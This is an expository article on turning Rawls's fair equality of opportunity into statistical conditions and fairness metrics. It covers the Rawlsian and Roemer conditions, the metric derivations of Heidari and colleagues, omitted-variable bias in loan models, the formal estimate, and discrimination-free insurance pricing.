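# Rawls's fair equality of opportunity as a statistical model of merit

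## Rawls's principle and the task of estimating merit

Fair equality of opportunity is the principle that people with the same talent, and the same willingness to use it, should have the same prospects in life wherever in society they start out. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, the American philosopher John Rawls (1999) made it part of a general account of how a just society distributes its advantages, and philosophers have debated it ever since. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists have also tried to turn it into a formula, because banks, employers and universities score people using records that are affected by race, sex and class. A model in Rawls's spirit would remove those effects and estimate the merit that remains. Whether anyone can build one depends partly on what Rawls meant and partly on what a statistical estimate is.

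### The principle in Rawls's theory

In Rawls's thought experiment, people must agree on the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". None of them knows their own class, status, or natural intelligence or strength, so none can design the rules to favour themselves. He argues that they would settle on two principles. The first gives everybody the same basic liberties, such as the vote, free speech and freedom of conscience. The second allows inequalities of income, wealth and authority on two conditions. They must bring the greatest possible benefit to the least advantaged, which Rawls calls the difference principle, and they must be attached to offices and positions that everyone can compete for under fair equality of opportunity.

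Section 12 of the book explains what that last condition adds. A position that is open in law may still be out of reach, so Rawls wants everyone to have a fair chance of attaining it. People with the same talent and ability, and the same willingness to use them, should have "the same prospects of success regardless ...". He has in mind large, slow measures: schools that even out class barriers, and laws that stop too much property and wealth from accumulating. The passage does not discuss scores or selection formulas.

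Rawls's main reason for the principle, given in section 14, is self-development rather than efficiency. Besides a salary, people shut out of high office lose the chance to develop themselves through skilled and responsible work, which he counts among the main human goods. He would therefore forbid a country to reserve high office for one group even if doing so made everyone richer, including those excluded.

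The same section gives the principle a job within the wider theory. A criminal trial aims at a fact, the defendant's guilt or innocence, and can miss it. A series of fair bets has no such target; whatever each gambler holds at the end is fair because the bets were. Rawls wants the distribution of income to resemble the betting, and he relies on fair equality of opportunity to keep the game honest. (Whether a principle with that job bears on a single loan or a single hire is open to dispute.)

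Rawls also ranks fair equality of opportunity strictly above the difference principle, so no gain under the lower principle can justify violating the higher one. He applies this to Edmund Burke and Hegel, who both defended hereditary rule. Burke held that the great ruling families served the general welfare through their political wisdom, and Hegel defended inheritance by the eldest son because it secured a landed class fit to govern. Rawls replies that even if hereditary rule benefited everyone, including the poorest, that would not justify it. Burke and Hegel would have to show that abolishing it would leave the people with the fewest opportunities with even fewer.

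Rawls writes about social class, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* points out, his 2001 restatement mentions only a person's "social class of origin". The requirement that positions be open to all already rules out open discrimination by race or sex, but it does not obviously rule out subtler disadvantages, such as teachers steering girls into weaker classes. Statistical models that correct for race or sex therefore extend the principle. Rawls did not include them in the definition, but the extension is natural, since he objects to class because it is morally arbitrary and the same is true of race and sex.

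### What formal equality of opportunity leaves out

Rawls wants to improve on formal equality of opportunity, which he takes to mean that everyone has the same legal right of access to advantaged positions. Most later writers add that the positions must go to the best qualified applicants, however they acquired their qualifications, and the statistical literature uses this fuller version.

Formal equality of opportunity condemns a strict caste society, in which children take their parents' rank. But a caste can stay in power even after a society starts selecting on merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* (2002) retells a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a hereditary warrior class rules until reformers replace inheritance with an examination in military prowess, open to any young adult. The examiners are honest, but only the children of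 the wealthy pass, because everyone else is too poorly nourished to become strong enough. A defender of the new system can truthfully say that the examiners reject the poor for being weak, which is relevant to fighting, and not for being poor.

Williams's example also shows that many views are possible between the formal ideal and Rawls's. The society might feed its poor children, then offer them scholarships to military academies, then send coaches to every village. Views that require some such help in becoming qualified are called substantive equality of opportunity, and they differ over how much help is required. Even then, wealthy parents can pay for private fencing tutors. Fair equality of opportunity is at the far end of the range, because it requires that equally gifted and equally ambitious children have equal prospects, whether or not their parents can pay for tutors.

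*RAWLSNET* (Liu, Shafi and colleagues, 2021) gives a modern version. An engineering firm advertises its vacancies widely, reads every application and hires the most qualified engineers, but only men may attend engineering school. The firm has met the demands of formal equality of opportunity, yet hardly any woman will ever work there. This example is a little less clear than the warriors, because a rule keeps women out of the schools, and one could call that a breach of formal equality at an earlier stage. In the warrior case, no rule stops the poor from eating. The engineering case better illustrates the employer's dilemma. Liu and colleagues do not recommend ignoring the degree, since people who design bridges need to have studied engineering. But the firm may have to choose between the best engineer available today and a different person who would have been the best under fair schooling.

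According to Liu and colleagues, formal equality of opportunity concerns applicants' qualifications, meaning their skills, training and experience at the moment of hiring. Fair equality of opportunity concerns their talent and ambition, which don't appear on an application form. Liu and colleagues define talent as an innate potential to be good at some job, and ambition as the willingness to develop and use that talent.

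### Why talent may count

Rawls says that nobody deserves their place in the distribution of natural gifts any more than they deserve the class they start in. He doubts that people deserve credit even for effort, because the willingness to try depends so much on a fortunate family and upbringing. He therefore rejects reading his principle as a theory of desert, on which society owes the gifted their success once it has removed the unfair obstacles.

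Rawls allows talent and ambition to affect prospects for a different reason. Higher pay covers the cost of training, encourages people to learn, and draws them to the work where others most need them. If everyone gains when gifted people train as surgeons, everyone has a reason to accept a system in which surgeons earn more. A surgeon who has met the system's conditions for higher pay is entitled to it, as the winner of a fair game is entitled to the prize, but this entitlement comes from the rules and does not justify them. Rawls gives the example of singers whose voices have deteriorated. Their market value drops, but no one supposes that they have become less deserving people.

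Rawls also makes a comparison relevant to measuring merit, between a society with fair equality of opportunity and one without it. In the fairer society many more people get an education, so qualified workers are less scarce and employers pay a smaller premium for training. A worker's contribution, measured by what it adds to the value of a firm's output, therefore depends on how many others had the chance to learn the same skill. A statistician who estimates productivity from the pay records of an unequal society is measuring something real, but the figure for the same worker might be different in a fair one.

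### Merit as something to estimate

By the time a bank or an employer scores an applicant, it is too late to improve the applicant's schooling. In *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021) describe how researchers on fair machine learning have responded. These researchers take Rawls's principle, which concerns opportunities from childhood onwards, and apply it to the competition itself. On their reading, candidates should be measured by talent and motivation, and qualifications that reflect earlier unequal chances should be disregarded. This reinterpretation turns Rawls's principle into a problem of estimation.

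Johnson, Foster and Stine (2016), in *Impartial Predictive Modeling*, use "merit" to mean whatever value is relevant to the decision at hand, such as productivity in the job for a salary or the borrower's riskiness for a loan. They deliberately leave moral worth out of the definition, which fits Rawls well enough.

Nobody observes merit in this sense. A bank sees an applicant's records and later sees whether the loan is repaid, but repayment also depends on luck, such as whether a sound borrower loses a job. The bank can, however, use past borrowers to forecast repayment. Suppose it lent £100 to each of three people with five years of clean credit history, and they paid back £70, £80 and £90. Their average repayment, £80, is a sensible forecast for the next applicant with the same history. Statisticians call the average outcome among all people who share certain recorded features the *conditional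 expectation* of the outcome given those features. The average of the three past borrowers is an estimate of it.

With many features the bank runs out of people who match exactly, so it fits a formula. The simplest is a straight line. If the average repayment rises by about £4 with each further year of clean history, the line might be

predicted repayment = 60 + 4 × (years of clean history),

which gives £80 at five years. The 4 is a *regression coefficient*: the difference in predicted outcome that goes with one more unit of a feature. The gap between what a person actually did and what the formula predicted is the *residual*. The borrower who repaid £90 has a residual of +10, and the one who repaid £70 has a residual of −10. The line is only an approximation, and at eleven years it would have the bank expecting £104 back on a £100 loan, interest aside.

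Johnson and colleagues write the general relationship as

Y = E[Y | x, s, w] + u.

Here Y is the outcome the bank cares about, E[Y | x, s, w] is its conditional expectation given three groups of recorded features, and u is the error, the part of the outcome that the features do not predict. The error averages zero and is uncorrelated with any function of the features. For the best-fitting straight-line formula, the error need only be uncorrelated with the features themselves. If borrowers with long credit histories tended to have positive errors, for example, the bank could improve the fit by raising the coefficient on credit history.

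A residual reflects luck, but it also includes everything real about a person that the records miss, which may well include some of their talent and ambition. A feature's coefficient depends on which other features are in the formula. Suppose that people with long credit histories also tend to have more schooling, and that schooling independently predicts repayment. If the bank leaves schooling out of the formula, the coefficient on credit history will include part of schooling's contribution, even though the arithmetic is correct.

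### Sensitive, legitimate and suspect features

The same thing happens when the missing feature is race. A *sensitive attribute*, written s, is one that should not affect a person's prospects, such as race, sex or class origin. Johnson and colleagues base their work on the assumption that sensitive attributes "are not or ought not be" a relevant source of merit. This assumption combines an empirical claim with a moral one. For example, the empirical claim that race makes no difference to how well people repay loans may be false in a given set of records, but the moral claim that it ought to make no difference can still hold even if those records show a large gap.

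Deleting the sensitive attribute does not prevent discrimination, as American mortgage lending showed. In the 1930s, colour-coded maps of cities such as Birmingham, Alabama, marked some neighbourhoods in red as hazardous for investment. A bank that refused loans in the red areas turned away mainly black inner-city families without having to ask an applicant's race. The practice became known as redlining, and Johnson and colleagues use the word for any discrimination through features associated with a sensitive attribute.

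Nearly every useful qualification has some association with race, sex or class, so a bank that dropped every such qualification would have little left to predict with. Johnson and colleagues instead sort the remaining features into two groups. The modeller accepts group differences in a *legitimate qualification*, written x, as real differences in merit, and attributes group differences in a *suspect qualification*, written w, to unequal opportunity. In their loan example, education and credit history are legitimate, and the applicant's address is the standard suspect case.

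No one can determine this division from the data alone. A table of applicants to the engineering firm might show that most of the men hold engineering degrees and few of the women do. The table would look the same whether the schools barred women or welcomed women who preferred to study something else. Choosing between those explanations requires a causal judgement about how the difference arose. The division also requires a moral judgement about which causes a person should have to answer for, which is seldom easy because families do so much to shape what their children want. Johnson and colleagues openly take the groups of features as given and leave others to decide which account of the data is accurate.

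Their own example shows how unstable the sorting can be. They treat education as legitimate, but in a country where access to good schools depends on parental income, a follower of Rawls would consider it one of the first things to suspect. Credit history can also be suspect, though less obviously. Arif Khan and colleagues describe a borrower with a poor score who gets a loan at a very high interest rate, defaults because of the rate, and goes to the next lender with a worse score. If prejudice contributed to the first score, it also contributed to the second.

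Liu and colleagues, by contrast, let only talent and ambition justify unequal prospects. They put test scores and college places in a residual class of "other" features, which may influence a hiring decision but cannot themselves justify an inequality. This classification is closer to Rawls's wording, but it is hard for the bank to apply, because the bank has no record of talent or ambition and its files contain at best indirect evidence of them.

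A bank can use the same records to reach several estimates of one applicant's merit. It can leave race out of the formula. It can accept education as it stands and remove only the direct contribution of race, or it can also discount the part of education that reflects unequal schooling. Each calculation is correct given its assumptions, but each may lead to a different interest rate for the same person. Which of these estimates, if any, does fair equality of opportunity require?

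## The principle as a condition on probabilities

A bank cannot determine from Rawls's wording which estimate of merit to use. Economists have restated fair equality of opportunity as a condition on probabilities, which is precise enough to test. Computer scientists have since applied that condition to the predictions of statistical models.

### The Rawlsian condition

Lefranc, Pistolesi and Trannoy (2009), in *Equality of opportunity and luck*, sort everything that affects how a person fares into three parts. Circumstances, written c, are the factors that a society rejects as grounds for inequality, such as the parents' class. Effort, written e, covers the factors that it accepts. The name is misleading, because e may include things that take no effort at all, such as native talent. Luck is whatever remains, and it is acceptable provided that it does not favour people from particular circumstances.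 Equality of opportunity then holds if, for every pair of circumstances c and c′ and every level of e,

F(· | c, e) = F(· | c′, e).

F is a cumulative distribution function. F(y | c, e) is the probability that someone with circumstances c and effort e ends up with an outcome, such as an income, of y or less. The dot stands for every possible y, so the two sides must agree at every income, not just on average. If 30 per cent of doctors' children at some level of effort earn under £20,000, then 30 per cent of labourers' children at that level must too, and the same holds for any other income.

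The condition allows people with the same e to end up with unequal incomes. Lefranc and colleagues mention the Vietnam draft lottery, which could send one of two similar men into the army and leave the other at home. Such a lottery breaks the condition only if the odds depend on the men's social background.

The formula doesn't specify what belongs in e. Lefranc and colleagues take no side, but they point out that the condition becomes Rawls's if e includes talent and ability. The American economist John Roemer, whose framework they extend, writes in *Equality of opportunity: A progress report* (2002) that natural talent should arguably count as a circumstance, along with race and sex. If talent is in c, the equation holds only if gifted and ungifted people who try equally hard do equally well, which Rawls never asked for.

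Testing the condition is hard because surveys seldom record e. Lefranc and colleagues used French household surveys from 1979 to 2000, which recorded the father's occupation but not the child's effort, so they compared whole income distributions by social origin. This comparison needs the extra assumption that e has the same distribution in every class. The condition then implies that income does too, so a gap between classes is evidence of unequal opportunity. They found that inequality of opportunity tended to decline over the period.

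The reverse inference, from equal results between groups to equal opportunity, fails in one of their examples. In each of two groups, half the people make a low effort and half a high one, and luck then gives each person one of two equally likely incomes. In the first group, low effort brings 1 or 2 and high effort brings 3 or 4. In the second, low effort brings 1 or 3 and high effort brings 2 or 4. Both groups have a quarter of their members at each income from 1 to 4, but people who make the same effort have different prospects depending on their group.

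### Roemer's comparison by rank

Roemer has a deeper disagreement with the Rawlsian condition, which compares people at the same absolute level of e. He argues that circumstances shape effort itself. If schools spend the same amount on upper-middle-class children and on poor ones, the two groups will still complete different numbers of years, and he does not think a child should answer for that difference. He therefore replaces the level of effort with a person's rank within their own group, written π, and requires

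F(· | c, π) = F(· | c′, π)

for every π between 0 and 1. Someone at π = 0.9 has made more effort than 90 per cent of the people who share their circumstances. Suppose that effort in an advantaged group is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and in a disadvantaged group between 0.25 and 1.25. A person with an effort of 1.25 is at the very top of the disadvantaged group but only a quarter of the way up the advantaged one. Roemer concludes that the first of these people tried very hard and the second did not.

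*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) compares the two conditions using four job applicants. Sex is the circumstance, and years of education stand for effort. Alice and Bob each have 5 years, Anna has 3 and Ben has 7. The Rawlsian condition gives Alice and Bob the same prospects. It does not constrain Anna's or Ben's prospects, because no man has 3 years and no woman has 7. Roemer's condition treats Alice and Ben as equals, because each has the most education among applicants of their sex, and Anna and Bob as equals, because each has the least. Alice may then get a better job than Bob, although both have 5 years of education.

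The example makes the Rawlsian condition look somewhat better than it is. Rawls would want to know whether Alice and Bob have the same talent and ambition, and if girls have to fight to stay in school, Alice may well have more of both than Bob. When e is education, the condition does little more than forbid employers to treat equally educated men and women differently, which formal equality of opportunity already forbids.

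Roemer's condition can be applied without measuring effort if luck plays no part and more effort always brings a better outcome. Lefranc and colleagues show that the condition then reduces to F(· | c) = F(· | c′). A person's rank in effort within a group is also their rank in income, so giving equal incomes to people of equal rank makes the groups' income distributions identical. But every difference within a group then counts as effort, including differences due to luck or talent. Roemer accepts that this attributes too much to effort and calls the assumption conservative for that reason.

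Ranking also sits awkwardly with Rawls, because it assumes that effort would have the same distribution in every group if circumstances did not interfere. Lefranc and colleagues doubt that the argument carries over when e includes inherited gifts. (Whether comparing people with their own group's average belongs to Rawls or to Roemer matters again for adjusted qualifications.)

### From the conditions to fairness metrics

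Researchers on fair machine learning usually judge a model by a *fairness metric*, a statistic that should come out equal for every group. Heidari and colleagues derive several of these metrics from the two conditions. They treat the model as the policy and the irrelevant features, such as race, as the circumstances. For each person they then compare what the model's decision brings, a, with what the person is due on the factors they can fairly answer for, d. The difference,

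u = a − d,

is the person's advantage. It is positive when the model errs in someone's favour and negative when it errs against them. With d in the place of e, the Rawlsian condition requires that people who are due the same have the same chances of each value of u, whatever their group.

Suppose a bank approves or refuses loans, where Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay and Y = 0 for one who would default, and Ŷ = 1 for approval and Ŷ = 0 for refusal. *Equality of odds* requires that applicants with the same Y have the same chance of approval in every group. To derive it, Heidari and colleagues set d = Y and a = Ŷ. A good borrower then has an advantage of 0 if approved and −1 if refused, and a bad borrower has +1 if approved and 0 if refused. The Rawlsian condition requires that good borrowers in every group run the same risk of wrongful refusal and that bad borrowers in every group have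 the same chance of an undeserved loan, which is exactly equality of odds. But the result depends on setting d = Y, which assumes that the recorded label is what each person is accountable for.

*Statistical parity* requires the bank to approve the same share of every group. Heidari and colleagues derive it by giving everyone the same d, so that all applicants equally deserve a loan, but their medical example does not fit this derivation. In the example, an invasive examination is worth 1 to a sick patient and −1 to a healthy one, while going without it is worth −1 to the sick patient and 1 to the healthy one. Patients therefore benefit from a correct decision, so the condition would require equal accuracy in each group, not equal rates of examination.

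| Metric | What must be equal across groups | Due to each person, d | Received, a | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of odds | Approval rate among people with the same recorded outcome | Y | Ŷ | Rawlsian |
| Statistical parity | Approval rate | The same for everyone | Ŷ | Rawlsian |
| Accuracy parity | Average squared error | 0 for everyone | (Ŷ − Y)² | Rawlsian |
| Predictive value parity | Repayment rate among people with the same prediction | Ŷ | Y | Roemer's |

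Heidari and colleagues criticise accuracy parity because it treats an employee who earns more than they deserve the same as one who earns less. They defend predictive value parity when people should be held responsible for their risk rather than for the outcome. For example, the law punishes drunk drivers alike whether or not they crash.

The link between predictive value parity and Roemer is weaker than the table suggests. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, describe an algorithm that grades papers by 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students. It gives an A to 3 Buddhists and 300 Muslims, and a B to everyone else. In both groups, two thirds of the As and two thirds of the Bs are correct, which satisfies predictive value parity. But only 2 of the 102 Buddhists who wrote A papers receive an A, compared with 200 of the 201 Muslims who did,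 so equality of odds fails badly.

An A therefore places a Buddhist in the top 1 per cent of Buddhists, but a Muslim only in the top 99 per cent of Muslims. The derivation in the 2018 paper treats these as the same rank because a yes-or-no prediction has only two levels. Under Roemer's definition, they are very different. Lefranc and colleagues had noted that rank is properly defined only when no large block of people shares the same level of effort, and a yes-or-no prediction puts everyone into one of two such blocks.

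The grading example also illustrates a general conflict between equality of odds and predictive value parity. Ferrara (2026) explains in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that when groups differ in how often the true outcome occurs, no predictor can satisfy both metrics except in very restricted cases. Heidari and colleagues find this less troubling than it sounds, because the two metrics rest on rival views of what people are accountable for, and in a given setting at most one of those views is usually right. This is probably the most useful result of their work, and it holds despite the faults in particular derivations.

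### The neighbourhood experiment

Heidari and colleagues also ran an experiment to show that the wrong metric can do harm. Their data describe 1,994 American communities by 101 features, such as average family income and the number of police officers per head. A linear regression predicts each community's rate of violent crime. They rescaled and reversed the crime rate to give y, which runs from 0 to 1, with higher values for safer communities. They split the communities into those where Black, Hispanic and Asian residents together made up more than half the population, and the rest.

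The experiment needed a formula for how much a community benefits from its prediction ŷ. For majority-white communities Heidari and colleagues used

u = 1 + 0.5ŷy − 0.5ŷ,

and for the others

u = 1 + 3ŷy + 2ŷ − y.

They acknowledge that they made up these formulas for illustration. They then fitted two kinds of model under a series of limits on the mean squared error. Their own model maximises the average benefit of whichever group is worse off. The baseline maximises the average of ŷ − y, which earlier work had found to even out prediction errors between groups. The baseline quickly brought the differences in errors to zero but left the worse-off group with a low average benefit. With their own model, both the benefit and the differences in errors rose as the limit on error was loosened. They conclude that a badly chosen metric can be "devastating" for the disadvantaged group.

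The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The experiment judges success by the same quantity that their model maximises, so the model was almost certain to do best. The formulas also imply that, if predictions were perfect, a majority-white community with y = 0.5 would have a benefit of 0.875 and any other community with the same y would have 2.25. The majority-white group would in fact be the disadvantaged one at every mixture of crime rates except the worst. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also reports cases in which constraints meant to increase fairness leave some subgroups much worse off, so this experiment is not the only evidence of the danger.

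The experiment has little to do with fair equality of opportunity. Heidari and colleagues took their measure from one of Roemer's proposals, and the measure averages over each whole group, so it no longer compares people who are due the same. Raising the position of the worst-off group is closer to the difference principle.

### Where the mapping departs from Rawls

Rawls compares people who match in both talent and ambition. The mapping combines the two into one number, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge, so a talented person with little ambition can get the same score as an ambitious person with little talent. If they came from different classes, the condition would require them to have equal prospects, although Rawls's principle does not. This problem is easy to solve by holding talent and ambition fixed as separate numbers, but it is harder to solve in Roemer's version, because pairs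 of numbers have no natural ranking.

The Rawlsian condition also assumes that circumstances do not affect e, although Rawls thought that upbringing affects the willingness to try. If poverty discourages a gifted child, the child's e falls, and the condition allows the lower income that follows. I think this gap comes from Rawls's own wording, which refers to people with "the same willingness" to use their talents, rather than from the mathematics.

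The most serious problem is that the recorded label may itself reflect prejudice. Suppose a firm employs 100 men and 100 women who work equally well, but prejudiced managers rate 60 of the men and only 40 of the women as good. A model that exactly reproduces these ratings satisfies equality of odds, because everyone rated good gets a favourable prediction and nobody else does. Heidari and colleagues warn that past injustice can taint labels. Loi and colleagues later concede that there may never be a real-world label for which equality of odds is the right test.

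Equality of odds can hold without fair equality of opportunity even when the label is accurate. Suppose that in Williams's warrior society a few poor candidates grow strong, and the examiners pass every strong candidate and fail every weak one. Equality of odds then holds exactly, although hunger keeps nearly all the poor out of the ruling class. A metric that this society can satisfy belongs with formal equality of opportunity, even if it was derived from the fair principle.

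The name of one popular metric, "equality of opportunity", adds to the confusion. The computer scientists Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro gave this name in 2016 to a weaker form of equality of odds, which requires equal approval rates only among people with the good outcome, here the borrowers who would repay. A bank that approves 90 per cent of good borrowers from rich families and 90 per cent from poor ones satisfies this condition, even if it also approves half of the rich defaulters and hardly any of the poor ones. Rawls's principle applies from much earlier in life, whereas this metric leaves out of the comparison any talented person who will default because of bad schooling.

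Statistical parity avoids the biased label because it uses no label. Arif Khan and colleagues point out that it instead needs the assumption that talent and motivation have the same distribution in every group. A competition judged on those two qualities would then produce equal success rates. The assumption is reasonable for large groups at birth, but less so for the people who apply for a particular loan or job. Even where it holds, equally able people can have unequal chances when whole groups have equal success rates, as in the French economists' example of incomes from 1 to 4.

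The Rawlsian condition also does not require that positions go to people who can fill them, which is part of fair equality of opportunity. If an employer draws names from a hat, everyone has the same chance whatever their circumstances, so the condition holds at every level of e even though talent plays no part in the selection.

### How researchers use the mapping now

Two of the mapping's inventors have since made it more general and less Rawlsian. Loi and colleagues replace effort with a "justifier", which can be need, contribution, responsibility or anything else that justifies unequal outcomes under one's preferred theory of justice. They also require only that equally deserving members of different groups have the same expected benefit, whereas Lefranc and colleagues required the same entire distribution of benefits. A guaranteed £50 would therefore count as equal to an even chance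 of £100 or nothing. They accept that a lottery satisfies their principle, which they present as a necessary but not sufficient condition of fairness.

Their revision also moves the principle from procedures like Rawls's fair bets to imperfect ones like his criminal trial, which aim at an outcome already known to be just. A bank that has decided which applicants deserve loans can use the revised principle to check its errors, but the principle doesn't define what makes an applicant deserving.

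Other writers still go directly from the ideal to the metric. The thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes equal opportunity as an egalitarian ideal that Hardt and colleagues "translated" into a computable metric of the same name. It raises only the technical reservation that the metric needs true outcomes, which may be unavailable once a model is in use. Ferrara instead presents equality of odds as a purely statistical requirement and cites Rawls for a separate rule that gives priority to the individuals with the lowest chance of a good result.

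Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, argue that no statistic about a model can capture all of Rawls's principle, because the principle also calls for education and extra support for disadvantaged groups. They think the principle takes priority in hiring, and they note that philosophers usually read it causally, to mean that a person's class should have no effect on their chances. For loans, they base the metric on Rawls's difference principle instead. Simulations suggest that the worst mistake for a borrower is a loan they cannot repay, so Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recommend equalising the rate of such mistakes across groups.

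A lending experiment in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) gives another reason not to treat a metric as proof of equal opportunity. The experiment used separate models trained to satisfy statistical parity, equality of odds and parity in positive predictive value. Under all three, rejected women were further from the approval threshold than rejected men, so they would have had to change more to get a loan next time. The paper uses "effort" to mean this remaining distance, whereas Lefranc and colleagues use it to mean whatever already justifies a person's position. The women's greater distance from the threshold might reflect weaker finances, unequal opportunity or both, and the metrics do not show which.

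## Estimates that take qualifications at face value

Metrics test a finished model, but a bank can also try to keep race out of the estimates from the start. The obvious way is to delete race from the records before fitting the formula. The resulting *attribute-blind model* gives the same estimate to any two applicants with the same recorded qualifications, whatever their race, but, as redlining showed, race can still affect the estimate.

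### How a blind model uses the group

Johnson and colleagues demonstrate the problem with invented records of 1,000 people who took out loans of the same size. Each borrower has either high or low education and belongs to one of two groups, s− and s+. (Their table labels the feature "income", but their text treats it as education.)

| Education | Group | Borrowers | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
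| Low | s− | 450 | 225 | 0.50 |
| Low | s+ | 150 | 60 | 0.40 |
| High | s− | 100 | 20 | 0.20 |
| High | s+ | 300 | 30 | 0.10 |

Within each group, borrowers with high education default 30 percentage points less often. At each level of education, members of s− default 10 points more often than members of s+.

A blind model predicts default from education alone. Of the 600 borrowers with low education, 285 defaulted, so it predicts a default rate of 0.475 for them. Of the 400 with high education, 50 defaulted, so it predicts 0.125. These predictions differ by 35 percentage points, although education makes a difference of only 30 points within either group.

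The other 5 points come from group membership. Three quarters of the borrowers with low education belong to s−, so their average is 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.475. A quarter of those with high education do, so their average is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.125. A bank would reach the same figures if it guessed each applicant's group from their education and used that guess to assess them.

### The omitted-variable identity

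The same thing happens in any linear regression. Let x be 1 for high education and 0 for low, and let s be 1 for members of s− and 0 for members of s+. The full regression is

Y = a + bx + cs + e,

where Y is 1 for a default and e is the error. In the loan data a = 0.40, b = −0.30 and c = 0.10. A second regression predicts the group from education:

s = g + hx + v.

Here g = 0.75 and h = −0.50, because the share of borrowers who belong to s− falls from 75 per cent at low education to 25 per cent at high. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

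Y = (a + cg) + (b + hc)x + (e + cv).

A best-fitting line leaves an error that is uncorrelated with its features, so neither e nor v is correlated with x. The last equation is therefore the best-fitting line for Y on x alone, which is the blind model. It follows that

coefficient on x without s = coefficient on x with s + (slope of s on x) × (coefficient on s).

For the loans, −0.35 = −0.30 + (−0.50 × 0.10). Statisticians call the last term *omitted-variable bias*. It is zero only if the group makes no difference to the outcome once education is in the model, or if education does not vary with the group. Collecting data on more borrowers does not reduce it.

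In an extreme case, the bias accounts for the whole coefficient. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, cites an example from the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in which membership of a certain Facebook group predicts an applicant's insurance claims. Membership would probably stop predicting claims in a model that also included the applicant's genetic risk of cancer. An insurer barred from using genetic information would therefore be using it indirectly if it predicted claims from group membership.

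Omitted-variable bias can also make a qualification count for too little. *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi, 2018) gives a toy example of eight college applicants, four of them from a protected group that does better on the SAT, an American admissions test. The college rejects one protected applicant but admits an applicant from the other group with an identical record. In a linear model that uses SAT score and group, 100 more SAT points raise the predicted chance of admission by about 53 percentage points. When group is left out, the figure drops to about 24. The model without group gives the test too little weight because high scorers are often in the group that the college treats badly.

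The protected applicants in this example still have the higher admission rate, at three in four compared with one in two for the other applicants. A method that forces the rates to be equal would therefore make matters worse. Ghili and colleagues point out that one such method would relabel an admitted member of the protected group as refused before fitting the model.

Johnson and colleagues regard the bias in the loan example as a form of redlining. They call it "informative" redlining because education does help predict repayment, but the blind model gives education 5 points more weight than it has within either group. The extra weight hurts low-education borrowers, most of whom belong to s−. This can happen without any intention to discriminate, because the model is fitted only to predict repayment from education as accurately as possible.

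### The formal estimate

The remedy is to leave the sensitive attribute in while fitting the model and take it out afterwards. The bank first fits the full regression, which separates the contribution of education from that of the group. It then ignores each applicant's actual group and gives everyone the same value of s, usually the average. In the loan data 550 of the 1,000 borrowers belong to s−, so the average is 0.55 and the estimates are

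low education: 0.50 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.455

high education: 0.20 × 0.55 + 0.10 × 0.45 = 0.155.

The difference is now 30 points, the same as within each group. This is the *formal estimate*, which Johnson and colleagues propose as the statistical counterpart of formal equality of opportunity.

For a member of s− with low education, the full regression predicts 0.50. This is the formal estimate of 0.455, plus 0.020 because most people with low education belong to s−, plus 0.025 because this borrower does. Johnson and colleagues connect the 0.025 with disparate treatment, which in American law means using the protected trait itself, and the 0.020 with disparate impact, which means using something else that falls more heavily on the protected group. Deleting the group from the records removes only the 0.025, while the formal estimate removes both.

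The formal estimate helps only some members of s−. Compared with the blind model, it lowers the predicted risk of everyone with low education by 2 points, including the 150 who belong to s+, and raises the predicted risk of everyone with high education by 3 points, including the 100 who belong to s−. Those 100 had benefited from the blind model because their education made them look like members of s+.

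In a linear model, the choice of common value shifts all the estimates by the same amount. Treating everyone as a member of s+ would give 0.40 and 0.10, and treating everyone as a member of s− would give 0.50 and 0.20. The order of the applicants stays the same, but a bank that refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 0.45 would lend to people with low education in the first case but not the second. An advantage of using the average is that the predictions still add up to the 335 defaults that occurred.

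The method is older than its use as a definition of fairness. Johnson and colleagues found the same calculation in economic work from the 1980s, where it was a preliminary step that nobody had defended as fair. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to eliminate proxy effects from models that set prices or decide who is eligible for a service. Ghili and colleagues later called their version "train then mask". After training, they give everyone the same value of the sensitive attribute, then add the constant that makes the classifications most accurate on a separate set of records. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that the law could similarly require firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of nonsuspect variables.

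All these versions need the sensitive attribute in order to remove its influence. A rule that forbids a bank from recording race would therefore limit the bank to the blind model.

### The general form in insurance

European law forbids insurers to use a customer's sex to set prices, which gives actuaries a practical reason to solve the same problem. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, define a price that does not depend on the model being linear. Actuaries write d for the sensitive attribute, so let μ(x, d) = E[Y | x, d] be the expected claims of a customer with features x and d. The blind price is

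μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) P(d | x),

where the sum runs over the possible values of d. The factor P(d | x) is the probability that someone with features x belongs to group d, so it contains the guess about the group. The discrimination-free price replaces it with a fixed distribution P\*, the same for every customer:

μ\*(x) = Σ μ(x, d) P\*(d).

If the model is linear, then μ(x, d) = a + bx + cd. The probabilities in P\* add up to 1, so the price is

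μ\*(x) = a + bx + c × (the average of d under P\*).

This is the formal estimate. For the loans, P\* gives s− a weight of 0.55 and s+ a weight of 0.45.

The choice of P\* matters more when the effect of a qualification differs between groups. Suppose that only 10 of the 100 highly educated members of s− had defaulted, instead of 20. With the same weights, the estimates would be 0.455 for low education and 0.10 for high, and the bank would expect 313 defaults when 325 had occurred. An insurer that underestimated its claims in this way would lose money. *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) describes the actual shares of the groups as the most natural choice for P\*, but allows others that make the expected total match the actual one. In this example, a weight of 0.75 on s− would make them match.

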